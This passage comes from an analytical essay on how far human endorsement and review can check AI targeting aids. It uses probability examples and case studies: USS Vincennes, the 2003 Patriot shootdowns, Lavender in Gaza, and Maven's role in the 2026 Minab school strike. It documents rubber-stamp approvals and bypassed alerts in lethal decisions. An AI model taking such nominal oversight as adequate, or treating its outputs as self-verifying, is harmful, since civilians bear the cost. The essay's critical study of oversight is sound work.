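If her colleague endorses 90 per cent of wrong outputs instead of 20 per cent, he endorses them as often as right ones, and the probability that the output is right stays at 0.7 after he endorses it. His refusals are equally uninformative, since 70 per cent of the outputs he refuses to endorse are also right. He may be very honest, but his answer doesn't help her judge the output because he would have said much the same whether it was right or wrong.

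The value of an endorsement depends on how likely the analyst is to endorse a right output compared with a wrong one. The analyst who checks is 4.5 times as likely to endorse a right output, so her endorsement raises the odds that the output is right from 7:3 to 31.5:3. Her colleague is equally likely to endorse either, so the colleague's endorsement does not change the odds.

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) makes the general point with the example of a guru whose followers believe everything he believes. Once someone knows the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement adds no evidence for it. The same is true of a follower who agrees with the guru only 80 or even 40 per cent of the time, if he agrees just as often when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

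Counting endorsements can therefore be misleading. If a second analyst checks the output with the same skill as the first, and their mistakes are unrelated, her endorsement raises the probability from 0.91 to about 0.98. If she signs after only reading the first analyst's note, the probability stays at 0.91.

#### Competence on this output

Goldman distinguishes people who can answer a field's main questions from people who know the evidence and what others think of it. A mediating analyst may be an expert only in the second sense. He can know from months of testing that the detector is right 70 per cent of the time in local conditions, without being able to tell a launcher from a lorry on a blurred image. If he tells the operator that the system is sound, he is reporting that 70 per cent rate. She would be counting the same evidence twice if she also treated his confidence as a reason to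 raise the probability that a particular detection is correct.

Competence also varies with the task. An imagery analyst who catches four out of five wrong labels may be no better than chance at catching a bad forecast of enemy intentions, so her endorsement could be strong evidence for a label but no evidence for a forecast. Competence can also decline. Dorton's interviewees described two cases in which they lost trust because colleagues no longer recognised errors, and they blamed dependence on the AI. A headquarters that uses a system for long enough could therefore end up with no one competent to vouch for it.

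#### An independent check

According to Goldman, a second opinion can add evidence in two ways. The second person may reach the conclusion by a separate route, like another eyewitness. Or she may start from the first person's reasons, look for ways they could be wrong, and agree only after ruling those out. An analyst who studies the image before seeing the label has taken a separate route. One who sees the label first can still add evidence if she asks, for instance, whether the shadow would fit a lorry equally well.

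Even a careful check is only partly independent if the same thing can deceive both the analyst and the software. Suppose 10 of the 30 wrong outputs are caused by decoys that can also fool her, and she endorses 9 of those but only 4 of the other 20. In total, she endorses 13 wrong outputs along with the 63 right ones, so an endorsed output is right about 83 per cent of the time instead of 91.

Colleagues who are enthusiastic about a system may be less likely to have checked it. In the fact-checking study by Warren et al., people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice and used the evidence behind it less. The correlation between trust and use of evidence was fairly weak (−0.29), and the participants were not military analysts, but the result is still a reason to ask an enthusiastic colleague what he looked at.

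#### Freedom to say no

An analyst may notice an error and endorse the output anyway, because the targeting officer is waiting or because her superior has already praised the system. Suppose the analyst who checks would refuse 31 outputs, as in the table, but endorses half of them anyway. She then passes on an average of 66.5 right outputs and 18 wrong ones. The chance that an endorsed output is right falls from 91 to about 79 per cent, even though she judges the outputs as well as before.

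The operator who receives an analyst's endorsement can't see whether the analyst checked the output and was free to object. She might get a hint from how often the analyst refuses to endorse outputs. If the system is wrong three times in ten, an analyst who has approved 200 outputs in a row is either not checking or not free to object. With a very accurate system, a long run of approvals would be normal, so she couldn't use it to detect either problem.

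#### Finding out how well somebody vouches

Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be a layperson's best evidence about that expert. Laypeople can often check later what only an expert could judge at the time. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right town when the day comes can see whether it happens. Similarly, a patrol may eventually find out whether a vehicle that an analyst endorsed as a launcher was one.

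Counting how many of an analyst's endorsed outputs proved right mostly measures the system. If a detector is right 95 per cent of the time, an analyst who endorses every output will also be right 95 per cent of the time. A headquarters needs to know how many wrong outputs each analyst endorses, and it can find out fairly quickly by mixing known mistakes into the work. Out of ten mistakes, an analyst who checks would endorse about two, and one who rarely checks about nine. The chance that the first would endorse more than five is under 1 per cent, as is the chance that the second would endorse fewer than five.

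### Rank, unit and vendor

People also trust outputs because a senior officer or a respected unit uses the system, or because its maker has a good reputation. These are weaker grounds than an analyst's check, because the officer, the unit and the company have usually never seen the particular output. At best, these grounds are evidence of how good the system is in general.

#### Rank

A senior officer's example may influence people less than expected. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people in Britain to imagine a new employee at a consulting firm who could get help from an AI tool or a senior analyst. The employee saw which of the two either a superior or the other employees usually consulted, then chose one, and the client disliked the result. Participants rated the employee's regret on a five-point scale.

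Regret was 0.89 points higher when the employee had chosen the AI, and 0.25 points higher when the choice had gone against the usual practice. The extra regret from choosing the AI was about half a point smaller where using AI was normal. It made no significant difference whether the superior or the colleagues had set the example. However, regret is different from trust, and nobody in the story told the employee which kind of help to use, although the superior assigned the task. Kornowicz and colleagues think that a superior might have had more influence if the story had made the difference in status clearer. Rank is clear to everyone in a military headquarters, so it may well count for more there.

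Even if trust in people carries over to the system's outputs, it is a poor reason to believe them. A colonel who praises the detector after a briefing by the analyst is repeating the analyst's opinion with more authority. The praise also makes it harder for the analyst to disagree later, which reduces the value of the only endorsement based on a check. A headquarters can avoid some of this by having the most junior person give their view first.

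Some endorsements mainly protect people from blame. Kornowicz and colleagues found that people often shifted blame when they explained the employee's choice, and they cite earlier work suggesting that people sometimes prefer human advisers because a human can take the blame. An operator who asks a superior to approve a doubtful label may also want someone else to take the blame. The superior's approval changes who will answer for a mistake but doesn't make one less likely.

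#### The reputation of a unit

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) says that trust depends on reputation and on the talk that creates it, including gossip. This is the committee's judgement, and its model covers only two parties at a time. Kornowicz and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Alexander and others in which people adopted AI more readily after seeing others use it than after learning how accurate it was. If soldiers behave the same way, a system could spread between headquarters largely because others already use it.

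A good unit's experience with a system is still useful evidence. If the 18th Airborne Corps reports that an algorithm works well, the report comes from people who used it seriously and switched it off when it didn't work. But they had engineers at hand, and another headquarters may lack them or work in different conditions. Praise from several units can also come from one source. If three headquarters admire a system because of the same exercise, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that exercise. Goldman compares such agreement to a rumour, which doesn't become more credible because a second or third person has merely heard it too.

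#### The reputation of a vendor

A vendor knows its product best but profits from a favourable verdict. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain all of the difference, since companies might mainly pay for studies of drugs they already expect to work. A buyer should still learn more from a company's admission of a weakness than from its praise, because the company has no commercial reason to invent a weakness.

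A vendor's reputation also comes from past products. A company may have built an excellent map display and then connected it to a language model from another firm. The display's track record doesn't show whether the model's answers are reliable, even though both appear under the same company's name.

### When distrust of people reaches a sound system

Distrust seems to spread more easily than trust. *"If They Didn't Even Trust Their AI Teammate, I Wasn't Going To"* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 40 people flew simulated drone reconnaissance missions. They worked in pairs of linked teams, each made up of two people and an AI. People came to trust or distrust their own team's AI by working with it directly, while word of mouth between teams spread distrust in particular. People also favoured members of their own team when deciding whose opinion to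 trust. The experiment had only ten pairs of teams, so the result needs repeating, but the task is closer to military work than those in most studies of trust transfer.

Some of this is reasonable, since an error can be stronger evidence than a success, but word of mouth can make a single error look like several. In the earlier example, an operator who has seen one wrong label after ten correct ones is about 43 per cent sure that the detector is good. If she then hears about the same error from a colleague and takes it for a second one, her confidence falls to about 7 per cent. Details also get lost as the story spreads, so "it misses launchers in snow" becomes "it doesn't work".

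Distrust of people is a good reason to distrust a system if those people affect its outputs. Careless labellers produce a worse detector, and a unit that enters false ammunition figures will get a bad supply plan. Disliking the programme's manager is not a good reason, since the detector would label the same objects under a different manager. Balis and O'Neill ignore this distinction when they multiply trust levels, because a complete lack of trust in the organisation would then reduce overall trust to zero, however good the outputs were. This is a bad way to decide whether a label is right, though it may describe how people feel.

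The vouching calculation gives a better rule. If an operator learns that an analyst only repeats the system, she should lower her estimate to the system's own record of 0.7 and no further. An endorsement should lower the probability that an output is right only if the analyst endorses wrong outputs more often than right ones. An endorsement from someone who endorsed 30 per cent of right outputs and 60 per cent of wrong ones would reduce it to about 0.54, but such people are presumably rare. Participants in the studies by Erengin and colleagues seem to have followed this rule, since a less trustworthy teammate's opinion lost its influence but did not push them the other way.

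Human disagreement can also lead people to reject good outputs. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, second opinions did not improve accuracy, in large part because they often contradicted the AI when it was right. In a third experiment, some of the 336 participants could choose when to see a second opinion. Those who used this option followed wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. An operator may therefore do better to ask for a colleague's view when in doubt than to collect one on every label.

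Distrust of software can also spread to the people who use it. Kornowicz and colleagues cite studies in which patients trusted doctors less if the doctors used computer-aided diagnosis. In the naval incident, a whole section on the aircraft carrier lost its credibility for nearly half a deployment because of a misleading software label. An analyst who expects to be blamed for the detector's errors has a reason to endorse fewer outputs. If she becomes so cautious that she endorses only 50 per cent of right outputs and 10 per cent of wrong ones, her endorsed outputs are right 92 per cent of the time, about the same as before. Her record looks as good as ever, but she now endorses only 35 of every 70 right outputs, down from 63.

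## What operators can check before they approve

An analyst's endorsement is good evidence for an output only if she checked it and could have refused it. The same is true of an operator's approval. A real check needs four things:

- time to carry it out;
- information that does not come from the system;
- the skill to use that information;
- the authority to refuse.

An approval that lacks one of these may still satisfy a rule that a person must approve every strike, but the operator will catch few errors.

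Whether operators have enough time to check a target depends partly on when they can start. If an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare a fixed target, such as a naval base, with recent satellite images, checking 1,000 such targets would take 500 hours. That would require about 42 analysts working a 12-hour shift each on the first day of a war, but three analysts could do it in ordinary office hours over the five weeks before. A launcher that moves every night has to be checked on the day of the strike, at whatever pace the headquarters is working. According to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), a critical essay on the history of targeting, the US Army was aiming by 2024 for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour in its exercises with Maven. At that rate, a team of 20 would have 72 seconds each per decision.

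Operators can easily mistake reviews that rely on each other for independent checks. The essay gives an example from a book by Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, CIA analysts had the street address of a Yugoslav government supply office and estimated its position from three outdated maps. The strike hit the Chinese embassy instead and killed three journalists. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved there, but the military's database of facilities did not include the move. Several reviews missed the error because each relied on the one before.

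One analyst phoned headquarters that night to express doubts. When asked about collateral damage, he couldn't name a specific concern, and the strike went ahead. The authority to refuse is of little use if a person has to prove the target wrong before anyone will delay the strike.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system used human-written rules, not machine learning. The official US inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's recorded data with what the crew remembered. The data showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship and transmitting an F-14 fighter's code.

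According to the inquiry, the crew misread the data under stress and fitted it to the attack they expected. People often cite the case as one in which a crew rejected a correct machine. If the inquiry's account is right, algorithm aversion is the wrong name for the error, because the crew thought they were reporting what the system showed.

The captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. That was enough time to read an altitude twice, but little time to settle a disagreement. A nearby American frigate, the Sides, was independently tracking the same aircraft, and its captain judged that it was not a threat. Skill was a problem partly because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a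 small display.

The captain had full authority to hold fire, and one officer told him that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The system was right in this case, but the spoken report of a descent needed checking. A second person told to read the altitude from the display could have checked it in seconds.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the software misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

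The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found problems with all four conditions. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because its transponder had lost power. The crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on false alarms. It had also taught them to react quickly and to trust the system.

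The operators were formally free to hold fire, but they believed a missile was heading for them. If they had rejected the system's classification and it was correct, they could have been killed. They had very little to check the classification against, so this is a weak example of automation bias.

The software also faced conditions that did not suit its rules. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, note that rule-based systems often do badly in novel situations because they can only follow the rules they have. The British board found that Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover many types from around the world. In a 2005 report, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view and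 so few enemy missiles, even a very rare error was likely to happen somewhere. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The officers described Lavender as a machine-learning system that scored people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man.

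According to these sources, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 10 per cent were wrong. Commanders then approved the system for wide use. Checking whether a target is male catches few of these errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 marked people are not militants and that 10 of those 100 are women. A perfect check would remove the 10 women and leave 90 wrong names out of 990, or about 9 per cent.

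The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. The military and the officers therefore agree that Lavender existed and that intelligence staff used it. The figures of 20 seconds, 37,000 names and 10 per cent come from anonymous officers, and no public inquiry has tested them. The military's statement describes the required procedure but doesn't establish that analysts followed it, and the accounts of six officers can't show how common the 20-second check was.

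Later reporting focused more on what commanders had accepted in advance. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that orders issued at the start of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, and that the military often used crude estimates of how many civilians were present. If the sources are right, commanders also decided to accept a 10 per cent error rate. An operator who spent an hour on each name might have found more errors, but the officers said operators were not required to look at the raw intelligence and were to treat the system's output much like an order. That may be why the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare*, who were free to refuse, showed no special deference to a machine.

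### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave higher figures. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. In July the Associated Press (2026) wrote that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings. The findings were still unpublished in late October, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

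#### Outdated data

The officials agree that the military had outdated information about the building. According to The New York Times (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency data that reached Central Command, which ran the war, still labelled the building a military target. Yet sometime between 2013 and 2016, a fence had gone up separating it from the neighbouring base. Satellite images showed a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink.

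An analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed more general alerts that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

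#### The part AI played

In March, officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, likewise blamed the people who compile target lists for missing the changes in the images.

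Bloomberg's September investigation, which drew on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, gave Maven a larger role in the strike. According to EconoTimes's summary of what they said, military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, adds from the same investigation that some of these staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in them, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

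These accounts are consistent with each other. The error was in the records years before the war, Maven repeated it in a recommendation, and some staff seem to have taken the recommendation as evidence that the record was correct. If so, they counted one source twice, as the reviewers did in 1999. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack, so the newsletter's headline overstates the evidence. It is also unclear whether the strike would have happened without Maven. People had probably put the site on the target list long before, and a slower headquarters might have struck it too.

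#### What reviewers could have checked

Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, but the school building had been separate from the base for about ten years, which was plenty of time to correct the record. Albergotti writes that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Reviewers normally look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images. It's unclear whether anyone did, and a reviewer who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to.

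Software might have exposed the error by comparing every building on the list with recent images, whether or not a reviewer was suspicious.

The specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. According to Erfan's newsletter, Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one. If CNN's sources are right, junior reviewers also lacked the authority to challenge an old record, because senior commanders had already decided to accept it.

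UN-commissioned experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This is consistent with an accurate strike on a mislabelled building. The experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House and State Department rejected their report.

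### Whether a last-moment override is the weakest safeguard

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that last-minute human overrides are the least reliable way to correct a targeting system. He gives the example of a white van in a combat zone where intelligence has linked such a van to a threat. The operator has to judge this van by its movements, its timing and what is near it.

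Roughly, the argument is that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a person, developers can build them into a model. If the situation is too new for a model with extensive operational data, there is little reason to think that a tired person under pressure will do better. Any rule for striking vans also has to balance the risk of missing a real threat against the risk of striking an innocent vehicle. That balance is a matter of policy, so commanders should set it beforehand and not leave it to each operator.

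Some simple mathematics supports the last step. Let p be the probability that the van is hostile, W the harm done by striking an innocent van and M the harm done by letting a hostile one go. The expected harm of striking is (1 − p)W and that of holding fire is pM. Striking therefore does less harm only if

p > W ÷ (W + M)

If commanders consider a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a missed threat, operators should strike only when p, the probability that the target is a real threat, is above 0.9. An operator who weighs the two errors equally would strike at anything above 0.5. If each operator chose their own weighting, the protection of civilians would depend on who was on shift. However, this rule is only as reliable as the estimate of p, and a strike above the threshold can still be unlawful.

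Santoro would keep operators to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as an unusual pattern of outputs, and to stop it if necessary. Kahn (2025) also thinks, in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, that placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep both hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer is more reliable and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn would rely more on testing, doctrine and training.

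The Navy has good evidence that the computer does better on catapult launches, because every launch is much like the last and a failure is obvious within seconds. Such evidence is harder to get for strikes, because a headquarters may not learn for weeks what was inside a building it hit.

The white van argument also has a gap, because it applies only to an operator who has, in Santoro's words, "no more information than the system itself possesses". That describes the Patriot crew fairly well, but not Minab, where a reviewer could have opened a recent satellite image. A person facing a novel situation can also wait and find out more, rather than trust either the model or intuition. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have corrected its classification.

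Some evidence suggests that slow human review works. *Kill Chain* cites a study by John Fyfe, an American officer, of the air operations centre in the 2003 Iraq war. On shifts led by British officers, who took longer to weigh the risks of each strike, there were no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The British also worked under stricter rules of engagement, so slower review may not explain all of the difference. Santoro favours safeguards like these rules, which were set before the shift began.

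Earlier safeguards can fail too. Commanders bypassed the built-in alerts about outdated intelligence on Iran. If the commanders who approved Lavender knew about a 10 per cent error rate, they exercised judgement early and decided to accept the errors. Moving judgement earlier gives more weight to a few senior decisions, and a bad one then affects every strike.

### The case for a human decision on each strike

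Opponents of this view say the law does not allow commanders to settle everything in advance. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that these duties fall on people, who can't pass them on to a machine.

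The article doesn't mention approval in the final seconds, and staff could verify a fixed target days ahead. But the duty to cancel an attack would mean little if nobody could still stop it. US policy is less specific. Santoro points out that Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without specifying where people must exercise it.

In a 2012 article on banning autonomous weapons, the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that people have a duty not to delegate the authority to kill to a machine, because a decision to take a life requires human deliberation. This moral argument does not depend on error rates. Suppose a machine would wrongly strike 2 civilian sites in every 100 and a human staff would wrongly strike 4. Someone who looks only at outcomes would choose the machine, while someone who holds Asaro's view has to accept the two extra wrongful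 strikes to preserve human deliberation. In a new war, neither would know the two error rates, which is a good reason not to remove the human decision based on test results alone.

With decision-support systems, a person always makes the decision, so the dispute is about what that decision must involve. A 20-second approval satisfies neither side, because it adds almost nothing to accuracy, as Santoro would expect, and can hardly count as the deliberation Asaro wants or the verification the law requires. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses similarly told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

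Much of the disagreement disappears once deciding on each strike is distinguished from deciding at the last moment. Staff can examine each fixed target individually, with time and recent images, long before anyone is ready to fire. A person close to the launch then only has to stop the strike if something has changed. The disagreement remains for moving targets, where Santoro's argument is strongest.

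People who want a human to make the decision also argue that this leaves someone to hold responsible. Santoro would spread responsibility among designers, buyers, testers and commanders, and distinguish honest mistakes from negligence, as military law already does for soldiers. This seems reasonable, though responsibility shared among many people can be hard to enforce. A human decision doesn't guarantee accountability. People approved the Minab strike, but nearly eight months later the Pentagon had published no findings about who was at fault.

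### Qualification, certification and incident records

An operator qualification is a test that people must pass before using a system for a given task. Recurring certification repeats the test for individuals or whole units, at fixed intervals or after a change such as a new model. Incident records list wrong outputs, near misses and the circumstances of each. CSET's report on the limits of decision support recommends regular certification and incident reporting. These measures would probably affect the four cases differently.

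| Case | Operator qualification | Recurring certification | Incident records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Practice at checking spoken reports against the display | A team exercise with an airliner overhead during a surface battle | Useful if other crews had reported misreading altitudes |
| Patriot | Practice at recognising false alarms | A new test for Iraq, with many friendly aircraft and few missiles | Existed in part, since exercises had exposed identification failures |
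| Lavender | Little, unless operators also had time and could refuse | New samples to see whether the error rate had changed | Evidence of who had died, if anyone investigated |
| Minab | Staff would have known not to expect Maven to find outdated data | Planted outdated entries to see whether reviewers noticed | A route for the analyst's 2019 note to reach the target database |

Better-qualified operators would probably have helped most with Patriot, where the British board identified a specific gap in training. Hawley also concluded that the Army needed more expert operators and should rethink how much it left to automation. But training can't supply a missing radio link or a second satellite image, and a fully qualified officer with 20 seconds per name still can't check much.

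Certifying all 100,000 Maven users with two one-hour tests a year would take 200,000 hours. It would make more sense to test only those who confirm, propose or approve targets, and to let their certificates lapse when the model, the data or the region changes. Under that rule, a Patriot crew certified against generic missiles would have needed a new test before deploying to Iraq. The test should cover the staff as a group as well as individuals, because at Minab and on the Vincennes the necessary facts were available but did not reach or persuade the person who decided.

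Records are of little use unless someone has to act on them. The Defense Science Board's task force wrote that many training exercises had already shown that the system for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, and it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix. A record of the Tornado's loss might have made other batteries more cautious during the ten days before the F/A-18 was hit, although the software error was different the second time.

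Secrecy can also keep lessons from the people who need them. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the Minab strike, but Cohen reports that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. Central Command also had not ordered the standard in-depth intelligence review. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, but another source said both could have been done at the same time.

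At present the military may not know which strikes to include. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, asked about a death in the American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A spokesperson replied that the military can't tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. Public databases don't reliably provide this information either. The OECD entry *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) attributes civilian deaths, including those at the school, to the use of Maven's recommendations, but its summary is AI-generated from news coverage and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

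A useful record would have to begin before anything goes wrong. For each approved target, the system could store the output, the model version, the age of the underlying images, who checked the target, what they compared it with and how long they took. An investigator could then find every approval that took less than a minute or relied on images more than a year old. The system could also require anyone who bypasses an alert to enter their name and a reason for each target. That might not have stopped commanders in a hurry, but it would have taken them longer than dismissing all the warnings at once.

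An April 2026 Lawfare article argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the institutional commitment. The recent history of the military's programme for preventing civilian harm supports this. According to a letter from Crow, Warren and other members of Congress, the Pentagon's inspector general found that hiring delays and a lack of guidance from senior leaders had slowed the programme.

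After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's report. These functions could catch an old label if they compare it with new images or with notes in other databases, but they will repeat the error if they only check the same records. Commanders had already shown they were willing to bypass alerts, so they might bypass these too.
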